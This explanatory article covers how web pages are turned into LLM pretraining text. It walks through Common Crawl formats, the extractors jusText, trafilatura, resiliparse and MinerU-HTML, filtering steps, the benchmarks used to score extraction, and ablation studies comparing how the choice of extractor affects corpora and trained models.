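# How web text extraction and cleaning shape what language models learn

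## From a crawled page to training text

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure text collections in tokens. Most of the text comes from web pages, which first go through a pipeline, a series of programs that separate the words from the page's code, identify the language, and discard spam, duplicates and other text that developers do not want a model to imitate. Pipelines remove far more text than they keep. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known English corpus, contains about 2% of the crawled text it was built from.

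Outsiders can study only part of this work. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and that many developers who publish a model's parameters do not release its training text. Most public knowledge about web processing therefore comes from open corpora, most of which start from the same archive, Common Crawl.

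### What Common Crawl stores

Common Crawl is a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies pages from the public web and gives the copies away. It has collected over 300 billion pages so far, according to its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. It releases new material in periodic snapshots. The latest, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.20 billion pages from two weeks of crawling and takes up 382 TiB uncompressed (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes).

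The crawler receives each page as HTML, a text file in which tags in angle brackets mark elements such as headings, links and table cells. An article's HTML file also contains the navigation menu, cookie notice, links to other stories and footer, along with scripts and styling code that visitors don't see. Engineers call the unwanted visible text boilerplate. Many sites leave out the HTML tags that mark the main content, so a program that extracts only the article has to guess where it begins and ends.

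Common Crawl offers this material in two main formats. WARC files hold the server's raw response, including the HTML, and a record of the request. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted with a simple parser, so a team that starts from them can skip extraction and download less data. In the November 2026 snapshot, the compressed WARC files take up 87.78 TiB and the WET files 6.03 TiB, about a fifteenth as much.

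Wikipedia's page on Saturn, an example in Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide, shows the drawback. The HTML from a 2024 crawl is 634,511 bytes, and the WET text from a 2023 crawl is 80,489. Most of the code is gone, but the text starts with "Jump to content", "Main menu", "move to sidebar" and "Donate" before it gets to the planet. Many other pages have more text in menus and notices than in the content itself. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's C4 corpus, describes most of Common Crawl's extracted text as gibberish or boilerplate.

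Some text is lost even earlier, because Common Crawl cuts off the ends of very large pages before archiving them. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since then.

### The usual order of steps

Quick checks tend to come first, because every page they remove saves work later. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, filtered pages by web address before looking at their contents. They dropped pages on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mostly adult and fraudulent sites, and scored the remaining addresses by the words in them. They then ran an extractor, a program that turns HTML into text and is designed to leave out boilerplate, using features such as the tags and link density of each block of the page. Commonly used open-source extractors include trafilatura, resiliparse and jusText.

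The next step is language identification, for which most pipelines use fastText, a fast but simple text classifier. It splits a document into words or short runs of characters, looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each piece, averages the vectors, and passes the average through a single linear layer that gives a probability for every label. It ignores word order except within short sequences. This takes so little computation that fastText can run over billions of pages on ordinary processors. The version in the RefinedWeb pipeline was trained on Wikipedia to recognize 176 languages. The pipeline dropped any document whose top language scored below 0.65, which usually meant a page without natural text.

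Pipelines next apply heuristic filters, which are fixed rules about surface features such as length, punctuation, the ratio of symbols to words, or repeated lines. Deduplication then removes exact or near copies of documents and passages. Some pipelines also use a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each document, and keep only the documents that score above a threshold. This classifier is often a fastText model, as in language identification, but its labels are "good" and "ordinary" instead of languages.

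Pipelines filter harmful content at different stages. A blocklist of web addresses runs at the start, while C4 applies its list of banned words alongside its other rules. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses classifiers that detect toxic text.

The order of the other steps can also vary. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) deduplicated its corpus of more than 1,000 languages before filtering, so that each trial of a filter showed its effect on the finished data. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a corpus from Nvidia, scored documents for quality first and applied heuristic rules only to the low scorers. In any order, each step works only on what the earlier steps keep, so a quality classifier can't recover a table that the extractor dropped.

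*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM-Baseline, the remaining corpus in the table, and also released the unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens from which it was drawn.

| Corpus | Text from | Language step | Filters | Deduplication | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | WET files | langdetect; English | Line and page rules, banned-word list | Repeated three-sentence spans | 156 billion tokens |
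| RefinedWeb (2023) | trafilatura | fastText; English | Address blocklist, page rules, line clean-up | Near copies and exact passages | About 5 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them public |
| FineWeb (2024) | trafilatura | fastText; English | Address blocklist, page rules, most C4 rules, three new rules | Near copies within each snapshot | 15 trillion tokens |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | resiliparse | fastText; English | RefinedWeb's rules, then a fastText quality classifier that keeps the top 10% | Near copies | 3.8 trillion tokens |
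| Nemotron-CC (2024) | jusText | pycld2 and fastText; English | Three quality classifiers, with rules for low scorers only | Near copies and exact passages | 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | trafilatura | GlotLID; over 1,000 languages | Address blocklist, rules adapted to each language | Near copies within each language | 5 billion documents |

The sizes are not quite comparable. A language model wrote Nemotron-CC's synthetic tokens by rephrasing crawled pages. Thorough deduplication would also shrink some corpora much more than others. Su and colleagues estimate that DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens include only about 1 trillion unique ones, compared with 4.4 trillion in Nemotron-CC. Every corpus in the table relies on a single source of extracted text, a practice that *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) questions.

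### How much each step removes

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured the losses on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool. They ran several filters separately, each on the whole sample:

- The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens.
- A filter against repetition within a document left 45.3%.
- A filter that requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" left 50.4%.

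Applying all the RefinedWeb rules, which include these three filters and similar ones, left 13%. Deduplication and the quality classifier, the last steps of the DCLM-Baseline recipe, reduced that to 2.1%.

The three filters evidently overlap. If they removed text independently, together they would leave about 6% of it, but the RefinedWeb set leaves twice that, even with more rules. A page in Korean, for example, fails the English filter and will normally fail the test for English function words too, so how much text a new rule removes depends on which rules have already run. The late steps remove about five-sixths of the text that passes the rules.

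Removal rates also depend on whether documents or tokens are counted. In the RefinedWeb pipeline, 48% of documents remained after language identification and 23% after the heuristic rules, and deduplication brought the total removed to nearly 90%. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues report that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass FineWeb's English threshold. Both English shares, 48% and 40%, are well above the 28.2% that Mohri and colleagues found by counting tokens. Differences in extraction and page selection may explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly on English splits a Thai or Russian sentence into more tokens than the same sentence in English, which inflates the non-English share.

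*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, reports that the corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the banned-word filter, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The filter therefore removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the remaining ones, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word.

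In FineWeb, deduplication removed more text than any other step after the first round of filtering. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens left after filtering by URL, language and basic quality. Removing near copies within each snapshot reduced that to 20 trillion, and the remaining rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

### How researchers test a step

Researchers have to train models to find out whether removing text helps or harms them. In a data ablation, they process the same crawl in two ways that differ in a single step, train an identical model from scratch on each version, and compare the results.

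Penedo and colleagues, for example, compared versions of FineWeb by training models on them. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the same architecture and settings. To test a filter, the team trained each model on about 28 billion tokens. They trained two models per dataset version, each on a different random subset and from a different random starting point, and averaged their scores. They used longer runs of 350 billion tokens to check whether the gains added up. Each new test began from the steps already adopted, so it measured what a rule added to the earlier ones. In total, the team trained over 70 models and used about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which explains why the models were small.

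The team used eight benchmarks for scoring, including three that recur throughout this literature. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. ARC has grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description of an everyday situation. The team chose benchmarks on which small models beat random guessing, improve steadily during training, and score about the same when trained on different samples of one dataset.

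Results from small models carry over to somewhat larger ones fairly well. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods at several model sizes and correlated the scores at each smaller size with the scores at about 7 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.84 at about 400 million parameters, 0.96 at 1.4 billion and 0.98 at 2.8 billion. However, ten methods is a small sample, and the team trained no models above 7 billion parameters. They also acknowledged that they had not sufficiently explored how much scores vary by chance between otherwise identical training runs.

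That variation matters because the effects are often small. FineWeb's three new rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The team had cut large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, where a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over eight benchmarks and giving both models the same questions both reduce the error. Still, two runs per version give only a rough idea of how much chance in training can change a score, so a one-point gain from a single comparison deserves some caution.

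Scores from different studies are harder still to compare. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. In FineWeb's own evaluation, a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6% on MMLU. Li and colleagues trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of the same corpus and measured 26.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The larger model, with more training, should have scored higher. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different evaluation software and presented the questions differently.

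To combine tasks with different odds of guessing correctly, Li and colleagues rescale each accuracy:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, so the 26.3% above becomes about 0.02. Their main measure, CORE, averages this score over 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. They usually report it multiplied by 100.

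A subtler limitation is that both models in an ablation train on the same number of tokens, so discarding 98% of the crawl doesn't hurt a filter's result as long as enough text remains for the test. The loss does matter to a developer who wants to train for 15 trillion tokens, because a small corpus has to be repeated many times. Su and colleagues designed Nemotron-CC to address this problem, and Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, training on the unfiltered crawl eventually works better than training on filtered text.

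Ablations also miss whatever the benchmarks don't test. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only academic benchmarks and tested only models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. Choosing benchmarks for their early signal also excludes abilities that appear only in larger models or after longer training. When the FineWeb2 team applied similar criteria to 197 candidate tasks in nine languages, 84 passed. A filter could remove most of the writing in a dialect, or most pages about a region, without changing the average score if none of the chosen tasks covers that dialect or region.

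## How extraction tools separate content from boilerplate

A person can usually tell an article from a menu at a glance by its position, size and colour. Extractors for archived pages can't, because the layout depends on stylesheets. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Dripper* that archives such as Common Crawl typically store the HTML without them. Extractors therefore rely on indirect signs: menus consist mostly of links, articles consist mostly of sentences, and boilerplate tends to sit next to more boilerplate.

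### jusText, step by step

jusText, which Su and colleagues used for Nemotron-CC, relies on little else. It comes from corpus linguistics, where researchers need grammatical sentences more than lists or tables.

The program first deletes scripts and styling code. It then splits the page into blocks at every tag that normally starts a new block of text in a browser, such as the tags for paragraphs, headings, list items and table cells. Tags for links and bold type don't split a block.

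Next, jusText labels each block on its own, using three measurements: the length in characters, the link density (the share of those characters that belong to links) and the stopword density (the share of words that appear on a list of very common ones, such as "the", "of" and "and"). Stopwords serve as a rough test of grammar, since it is hard to write English sentences without them and menus contain few. Docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0*, the documentation for a version of the tool in the programming language Rust, lists the default thresholds. jusText applies them in this order:

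1. A block with a link density above 0.2 is bad.
2. A block under 70 characters is bad if it contains any link, and "short" if it doesn't.
3. A block with a stopword density of at least 0.32 is good if it has more than 200 characters, and "near-good" if it has fewer.
4. A block with a stopword density between 0.30 and 0.32 is near-good.
5. Any other block is bad.

"Short" and "near-good" are provisional labels. jusText settles them by comparing each uncertain block with its neighbours, and a copy of the Python code on Polar, a funding site for open-source software, shows how:

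- A short heading becomes near-good if a good block follows within about 200 characters.
- For every other short block, jusText finds the nearest good or bad block in each direction. If the two have the same label, the short block gets that label too. If they differ, the short block becomes good only when a near-good block lies between it and the bad one.
- A near-good block becomes good unless the nearest good or bad blocks on both sides are bad.

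The start and end of the page count as bad blocks. An invented page about a ferry shows the result:

| Part of the page | Text | Characters | First label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Home Timetable Tickets Contact (all links) | 30 | Bad | Removed |
| Headline | The island ferry | 16 | Short | Kept |
| Paragraph | The ferry to the island leaves from the old harbour at nine in the morning and comes back at six. It takes an hour in good weather, but it can be late in the winter, so bring a book and a coat for the wait on the open deck. | 223 | Good | Kept |
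| Price table | Adult, £12, Child, £6 (one block per cell) | 2 to 5 each | Short | Kept |
| Comment | We took it in May and had the deck to ourselves. It was the best part of the trip. | 82 | Near-good | Kept |
| Cookie notice | We use cookies. Read our policy. (the second sentence is a link) | 32 | Bad | Removed |

The menu and the cookie notice fail the link test. The paragraph passes because about half its words are stopwords. The comment also has plenty of stopwords, but it is too short to count as good straight away.

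jusText reclassifies the headline as near-good because of the paragraph below it, and then as good. The four table cells come between a good block (the paragraph) and a bad one (the cookie notice), so jusText would normally remove them. It keeps them because the near-good comment is between them and the cookie notice. It then reclassifies the comment as good too.

Whether jusText keeps the prices therefore depends on the comment. If the visitor had written only "Lovely trip, thanks!", jusText would have classed the comment as short and removed both it and the prices. jusText would also class a cookie notice with 100 characters of ordinary prose and no link as near-good, and if the notice were in the same position, jusText would keep it as the last paragraph of the article.

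The stopword test also requires the right list for the page's language, so a pipeline has to guess the language from the raw HTML before it can extract the text. With the wrong list, nearly every long block fails. The Rust version counts words by splitting at spaces, according to Docs.rs, so in languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, it can treat a whole sentence as a single word.

### trafilatura, resiliparse and the WET converter

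trafilatura, the extractor for RefinedWeb, FineWeb and FineWeb2, has many more rules. Barbaresi (2021), in *Trafilatura*, presented it as a tool for building text collections that can also extract readers' comments and metadata.

Trafilatura starts with hand-written patterns for tags and for the class names that web designers give to parts of a page. It deletes menus, sidebars and footers that match one set of patterns, and uses another set to find the containers that usually hold the main text, such as a section with the class name "entry-content". *stages.text.download.html_extractors.trafilatura*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's data pipeline, describes the next steps. Trafilatura checks each element by its type, text length and link density. If the result seems faulty, it runs other algorithms, compares their output and prefers longer texts with fewer impurities. If these fail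 too, it searches the page for any text elements it may have missed.

Trafilatura's fallbacks are themselves complete extractors. In the current source code, the first is readability, a relative of the algorithm behind browsers' reader modes. The second is jusText with looser settings, including length limits of 50 and 150 characters instead of 70 and 200.

A comment in the code shows how its developers choose such settings. jusText's output may replace an earlier extraction only if that extraction is at most three times as long. The developers tried limits between two and four. On every page where the ratio was between three and four, jusText's output had wrongly replaced a longer text that was closer to the target. Such tuning can make an extractor very dependable on familiar types of pages. However, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AICC* that rules written for one failure often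 don't generalize and may conflict with older rules.

Users can also set trafilatura to favour precision (leaving out boilerplate) or recall (keeping all the content). In Weights & Biases' *246*, notes from a qualitative comparison, the precision setting reduced noise well but sometimes removed too much, often cutting a title such as "a-b" down to "a". The recall setting produced output similar to resiliparse's, with less noise but some obvious boilerplate.

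resiliparse, the extractor for DCLM-Baseline, makes a single judgment about each part of the page and has no fallbacks. It walks through the tree of nested HTML elements and skips those whose tags, class names or other attributes match its patterns for navigation, sidebars, advertisements, pop-ups and hidden text. It outputs the text of everything else. The notes on Weights & Biases point out the main weakness of this approach, which is that noise inside the content itself stays. If a site wraps its newsletter advertisement in an ordinary paragraph halfway through an article, no pattern will match it.

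Li and colleagues found resiliparse about eight times as fast as trafilatura, an advantage when a team has billions of pages to process. Pipelines can also check the extracted text afterwards. NVIDIA's pipeline, for example, applies a stopword test to resiliparse's output, using jusText's threshold of 0.32 by default.

Common Crawl's converter for WET files extracts a page's text without separating the main content from boilerplate. On the ferry page, it would return the menu, the prices and the cookie notice along with the article. It would never discard the main text as boilerplate, but it leaves all the cleaning to later steps.

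### Extractors that learn from labelled pages

People set the thresholds in jusText and the patterns in trafilatura by looking at pages and adjusting the rules. Researchers have also tried to learn the rules from pages where people have marked the main content. Boilerpipe, which Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl introduced in 2010, learned a decision tree from 621 news pages. The tree started with 67 features, but after pruning only the word count and link density remained, measured for a block and for the blocks directly before and after it. The developer of jusText chose similar features by hand.

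Web2Text, by Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff (2018), used two small neural networks. One scored each block as content or boilerplate, and the other scored each pair of adjacent labels. The program then searched for the sequence of labels with the highest total score, so the surrounding blocks could determine the label of a doubtful one. This serves the same purpose as jusText's relabelling, but uses learned scores instead of fixed rules. BoilerNet, by Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2020), used almost no hand-designed features. It passed only the tags and words of each block to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, and ran through the blocks in both directions.

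These systems had very few pages to learn from; the dataset created for BoilerNet contains 180. A large language model has already learned a great deal about web pages, so an alternative is to give it the HTML and ask for the main text. ReaderLM-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, works this way. But HTML files are long, and 21% of the 14,000 that Liu and colleagues examined had more than 128,000 tokens. A model that writes out the text can also repeat itself or add words that aren't on the page.

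MinerU-HTML, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in November 2025, uses a language model to label the text rather than write it. Ma and colleagues call the system MinerU-HTML, while Liu and colleagues at the same laboratory call it Dripper. The two versions differ in a few details and in their test scores.

#### Simplifying the page

The program removes scripts, styling code, page headers and sidebars. It also removes every tag attribute except class and id, whose values often suggest what a block is for. Then it cuts the page into numbered blocks, keeping most tables and lists whole.

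In Ma and colleagues' version, the program shortens long paragraphs to their first 200 characters and large tables to a sample of their cells, because the model only needs enough of a block to recognize it. This reduces the average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735. A second copy of the page keeps the full text with the same block numbers.

#### Labelling the blocks

A model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block of the simplified page "main" or "other". The program then takes the "main" blocks from the full copy, so the model writes none of the extracted text.

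The team also restricts what the model can output. A language model normally scores every token in its vocabulary and then picks a likely one. Here the program rules out every token that doesn't fit a fixed format and supplies the punctuation and block numbers itself, so the model only picks between the two labels. This prevents invented text and malformed output, though the model can still pick the wrong label. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the restriction raised the score only from 87.3% to 87.8% when the model had its full training data, so its main benefit is guaranteeing usable output.

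Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger language model, instead of human annotators to label the blocks of about 986,000 pages, then trained the small model to reproduce its labels. A version trained on only 2,000 pages scored 78.8%, higher than any of the conventional extractors they tested.

#### Reusing rules across a site

Liu and colleagues' version processes 3.08 pages per second on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that rate, it would need about 23 years to process the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot, and more than 3,000 years for the 300 billion pages Common Crawl has collected in total.

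Ma and colleagues therefore run the model on very few pages. Most sites produce their pages from templates, so a shop's product pages have nearly the same HTML structure. The program groups similar pages within each subdomain and runs the model on one representative page per group. It then turns the model's labels into rules about positions in the HTML tree, such as "keep the second section inside the main container", and ordinary processors apply those rules to the rest of the group. The team estimates that 300 billion pages form about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to run on only 0.4% of pages.

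Ma and colleagues say that this keeps the quality of page-by-page processing. The system's benchmark scores can't really confirm that, because the test pages come from more than 5,000 domains and few would share a template. Rules from one representative page could plausibly fail on a page with an extra element, such as the first article on a site to receive comments.

### How extractors score against human labels

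To test extractors, the Shanghai team built WebMainBench, a benchmark of 7,887 pages. About 90% are random pages from Common Crawl and the rest come from popular sites. One person marked the main content of each page, a second corrected the marks and a third made the final decision. They followed instructions to include abstracts, reference lists, readers' comments and forum posts, and to exclude advertisements, links to related articles, usernames and timestamps.

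The main measure is ROUGE-N F1 with N = 5, which compares every sequence of five consecutive words in the extracted text with those in the human-marked text:

precision = matching sequences / all sequences in the extracted text

recall = matching sequences / all sequences in the human-marked text

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An article of 100 words contains 96 overlapping five-word sequences. If an extractor returns the whole article followed by 50 words of menu text, it produces 146 sequences, of which 96 match. Recall is 1, precision is 0.66 and F1 is 0.79. If the extractor instead drops one word from the middle of the article, F1 is 0.95, because five sequences contained that word. The benchmark score is the average F1 over all pages.

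In Ma and colleagues' test, MinerU-HTML scored 81.8%, trafilatura 63.6% and resiliparse 62.3%. Liu and colleagues reported 87.8% for their version of MinerU-HTML on 7,809 pages from the same benchmark. In that test, trafilatura and resiliparse scored within a point of their earlier results, so most of MinerU-HTML's six-point gain probably comes from changes to the model rather than the slightly different set of pages.

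Liu and colleagues also tested many more extractors, and ran them on the Web Content Extraction Benchmark (WCEB), a collection of older datasets. The table gives each tool's result in its best output format:

| Extractor | WebMainBench F1 | WCEB F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| magic-html | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Readability | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| trafilatura | 64.0% | 78.3% |
| resiliparse | 62.9% | 72.3% |
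| html2text | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| jusText | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 22.8% | 30.8% |

html2text is a plain converter that doesn't try to remove boilerplate, yet on WebMainBench it scored less than four points below trafilatura and well above jusText. It seems that the conventional extractors lose almost as much by dropping main content as html2text loses by keeping everything else. The output format also has an effect. The human-marked text is in Markdown, which uses symbols to show headings and lists, and trafilatura scored three points lower when it returned plain text.

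MinerU-HTML's developers also built WebMainBench, which probably helps their system's score. They decided what the benchmark counts as main content, and their prompt for DeepSeek to label the training pages follows similar principles. Both exclude metadata, for example. Their model could learn this definition from nearly a million pages, while the other extractors had their own definitions. jusText scores low partly because it deliberately drops lists and fragments that WebMainBench counts as content.

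People have long disagreed about what counts as boilerplate. The guidelines for CleanEval, a 2007 competition in boilerplate removal, required annotators to keep list items, but the later KrdWrd guidelines treated lists as boilerplate unless they contained full sentences. An extractor that follows one set of guidelines perfectly will lose points under the other.

#### Tests on other benchmarks

The WCEB is a useful check because its pages and labels come from other groups. Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues assembled it for a 2023 comparison of extraction algorithms. Its 3,985 pages include the CleanEval set and several collections of news and blog articles. In the comparison, trafilatura had the highest average score of any single tool, and tools with hand-written rules generally did better than the neural extractors of the time, including Web2Text and BoilerNet. The study isn't fully independent,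 since Bevendorff is also the main developer of resiliparse, one of the tools it covered.

Dripper's lead over trafilatura is 24 points on WebMainBench but only 3 on the WCEB, where Ma and colleagues' version leads by less than 2 points, 80.0% to 78.3%. The WCEB's older pages are mostly articles, which suit hand-written rules, while WebMainBench has more of the forums and irregular layouts found in a random crawl. Pretraining corpora come from such crawls, so the larger gap may be closer to what a developer would see. But some of that gap surely comes from the shared definition of main content, and the scores don't show how much. The Shanghai team ran Dripper's tests on both benchmarks.

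trafilatura also does best on a test by its own developers. They mark short segments of each page that an extractor should keep or drop, and count how often it gets them right. A 2021 round used 500 documents with 1,487 text segments and 1,496 boilerplate segments. Results published by Trafilatura for version 1.2.2 give it an F-score of 90.9% in its standard setting. This measure ignores everything on a page outside the chosen segments, so the result isn't comparable with the 64% and 78% above.

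#### A language model as judge

Ma and colleagues also compared MinerU-HTML and trafilatura without human labels. For each of 10,000 pages, they asked a DeepSeek model which tool's text was better. After adjusting for how common each type of page was, they found that the model chose MinerU-HTML's text 72% of the time.

The judge's preference closely followed length. It chose MinerU-HTML's text in 75% to 98% of cases when that text was longer, depending on how much longer, and trafilatura's in 51% to 92% of cases when trafilatura's was longer. The team concludes that MinerU-HTML's additional text, about 16% per document on average, is mostly real content. Individual pages give this some support, including one where trafilatura had dropped much of the article. But a judge that favoured longer texts regardless of content would produce a similar pattern. DeepSeek also labelled the training data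 for Liu and colleagues' version of MinerU-HTML, so its approval is weaker evidence than a human reader's would be.

### Why a higher score may not produce a better model

An extractor's agreement with human labels seems only loosely related to how well models perform when trained on its output. jusText scores far below trafilatura and resiliparse on WebMainBench, yet Su and colleagues used it to build Nemotron-CC. *Beyond a Single Extractor* reports that developers based their choice among these three tools on inspecting the output and on the comparable benchmark scores of models trained on it. MinerU-HTML's F1 score was 18 points higher than trafilatura's, but the accuracy of a model trained on its output was about one point higher.

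Part of the explanation is that most of the extractor's mistakes never reach the training data. If an extractor leaves the same cookie notice on a million pages, every one of those pages lowers its benchmark score, but a later rule or deduplication may delete the notice. Heuristic filters may also remove pages with badly mangled text. WebMainBench consists mostly of random crawled pages, and a typical pipeline discards the great majority of such pages whichever extractor it uses. An extractor's average score over all pages may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles the pages that remain for training.

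The average also gives every page the same weight, but models train on tokens, so one long manual can affect a model more than dozens of short notices. Half the pages in WebMainBench have fewer than 700 tokens of main text, while the mean is about 2,300.

F1 also weights missing and surplus text similarly, though they may affect a model very differently. An extra navigation menu at the top of a page uses some computation and teaches the model a little about menus. A missing step in a proof or recipe, even a single sentence, can make the rest of the text impossible to follow.

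Annotators mark the text that serves a page's purpose, which may differ from the text that helps a model learn. WebMainBench keeps forum posts but removes the usernames, which may be the only sign of who is answering whom in a long discussion. Spam can be the main content of its page, so an extractor is scored as correct for keeping it.

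## What the choice of extractor changes in the corpus and the model

Two teams showed in 2024 that text from a dedicated extractor is better for training than the text in Common Crawl's WET files, which C4 and several other early corpora had used. Penedo and colleagues trained models on 28 billion tokens of WET text and on the same amount of text extracted from WARC files with trafilatura. They filtered the pages only for English, using fastText, so no later step could clean up the WET text. The models trained on trafilatura's output scored clearly higher.

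Li and colleagues found a gap even after applying RefinedWeb's rules to each kind of text. Their models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on about 29 billion tokens. The team also profiled the extractors on about 900,000 pages:

| Text from | Characters per page | Tokens per page | Speed (MB per second per core) | CORE (22 tasks) | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WET files | 6,580 | 2,824 | – | 20.7 | 12.2 |
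| resiliparse | 3,227 | 1,329 | 4.55 | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| trafilatura | 2,901 | 1,179 | 0.56 | 24.5 | 12.5 |

Resiliparse and trafilatura scored about the same on CORE, and WET text scored more than three points lower than either. The team chose resiliparse for its speed. Across all 53 tasks, trafilatura scored only slightly higher than WET text, but CORE is probably the better guide for models this small.

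The WET version of a page is about twice as long as the other two, and most of the extra text is boilerplate. With a fixed training budget, a model trained on WET text therefore learns from much less of the pages' actual content. This dilution may explain most of the gap, but neither experiment can separate it from any harm that the boilerplate itself does.

One of Li and colleagues' sample pages is a New York Times list of antiques markets from 1990. In the WET version, long menus of newspaper sections surround the list. resiliparse removes the menus but keeps the publication date and a notice about the newspaper's digitized archive. trafilatura removes those too, leaving a calendar of market days and phone numbers. Its text is cleaner but lacks the one line that shows how old the information is.

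### The same crawl through three extractors

Later work has mostly compared dedicated extractors with each other. The most detailed study of general web text is *Beyond a Single Extractor*, which researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington published in February 2026. They ran resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText on the same WARC files and processed each version with the DCLM-Baseline recipe, with the quality classifier set to keep the top-scoring 11% of documents.

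Benchmark scores were close across the three extractors. On a newer version of CORE, models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 29.6 with trafilatura, 29.3 with jusText and 28.5 with resiliparse. With models of about 7 billion parameters, resiliparse moved from last to first, with scores of 42.6 for resiliparse, 41.9 for trafilatura and 41.2 for jusText.

The team then trained the smaller model three times on the resiliparse version and three times on the trafilatura version. The resiliparse runs scored 28.5, 27.5 and 28.8 (mean 28.3, standard deviation 0.7), and the trafilatura runs scored 29.6, 27.7 and 28.5 (mean 28.6, standard deviation 1.0). The best and worst trafilatura runs were 1.9 points apart, more than the gap between any two extractors at either model size. These benchmarks give no reason to prefer any of the three extractors.

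The corpora differed a great deal in size and in which pages they contained. From the files used for the larger models, resiliparse left 193 billion tokens, trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one, so whether they reached the training data depended on the choice of extractor.

### How extraction changes a filter's verdict

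Filters run on the extracted text, so whether a page passes can depend on the extractor. One widely used rule removes documents with fewer than 50 words. Suppose a help page has a 40-word answer followed by three short replies that bring the total above 50. The page passes if the extractor keeps the replies, but if it drops them, the filter removes the answer as well.

The extractor affects the quality classifier differently, because fastText averages over the whole document. If 100 words of menu remain next to a 300-word article, they make up a quarter of the average, which can easily push a borderline page below the threshold. The threshold also changes with the extractor, because keeping the top 11% of each version means ranking each page against others extracted the same way.

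Leftover boilerplate can also affect the classifier's training. Li and colleagues used resiliparse to extract the corpus, but they took the "ordinary" examples for their classifier from text extracted with trafilatura. They suspect that this helped, though they did not test it. If the examples had contained more menus and notices, the classifier might have learned to recognize those instead of judging the main text.

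Deduplication adds some differences that matter less. If two pages are near copies, one version of the corpus may keep the first and another the second, so the page lists differ even though the content is almost the same. *Beyond a Single Extractor* measured this effect by combining the versions and deduplicating the result again. This removed only 7–8% of the tokens, so near copies explain a small part of the disagreement.

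The number of tokens an extractor yields depends on the filters that follow it, because they act on the extracted text. Su and colleagues compared jusText and trafilatura on 13 Common Crawl snapshots. After filtering and deduplication, jusText left 1,380 billion tokens and trafilatura 994 billion. jusText also left 28.6% more tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality, which was an important reason they chose it. But in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, jusText left slightly fewer tokens than trafilatura. The two pipelines used different filters and classifiers, so a developer who relied on either result could easily choose the wrong extractor for a third pipeline.

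### Combining the extractors' pages

If each extractor keeps pages that the others lose, a developer can run all three and pool the surviving pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* tests this by taking every page that survived in any version and keeping one copy of its text. Where several versions of a page survived, the team either chose one at random or preferred resiliparse, then trafilatura, then jusText. The table shows results for the fixed order of preference and for a simpler alternative, which uses resiliparse alone with a lower quality threshold. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 276 billion tokens.

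| Corpus | Documents kept by the classifier | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| resiliparse | Top 15% | 540 billion | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| resiliparse | Top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Three extractors | Top 11% of each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Three extractors | Top 11% for resiliparse, top 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

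The largest combined corpus has 71% more tokens than the original, or 58% more after the second round of deduplication. Part of that increase comes from the looser thresholds for trafilatura and jusText. With the same threshold for all three extractors, combining them adds 46%.

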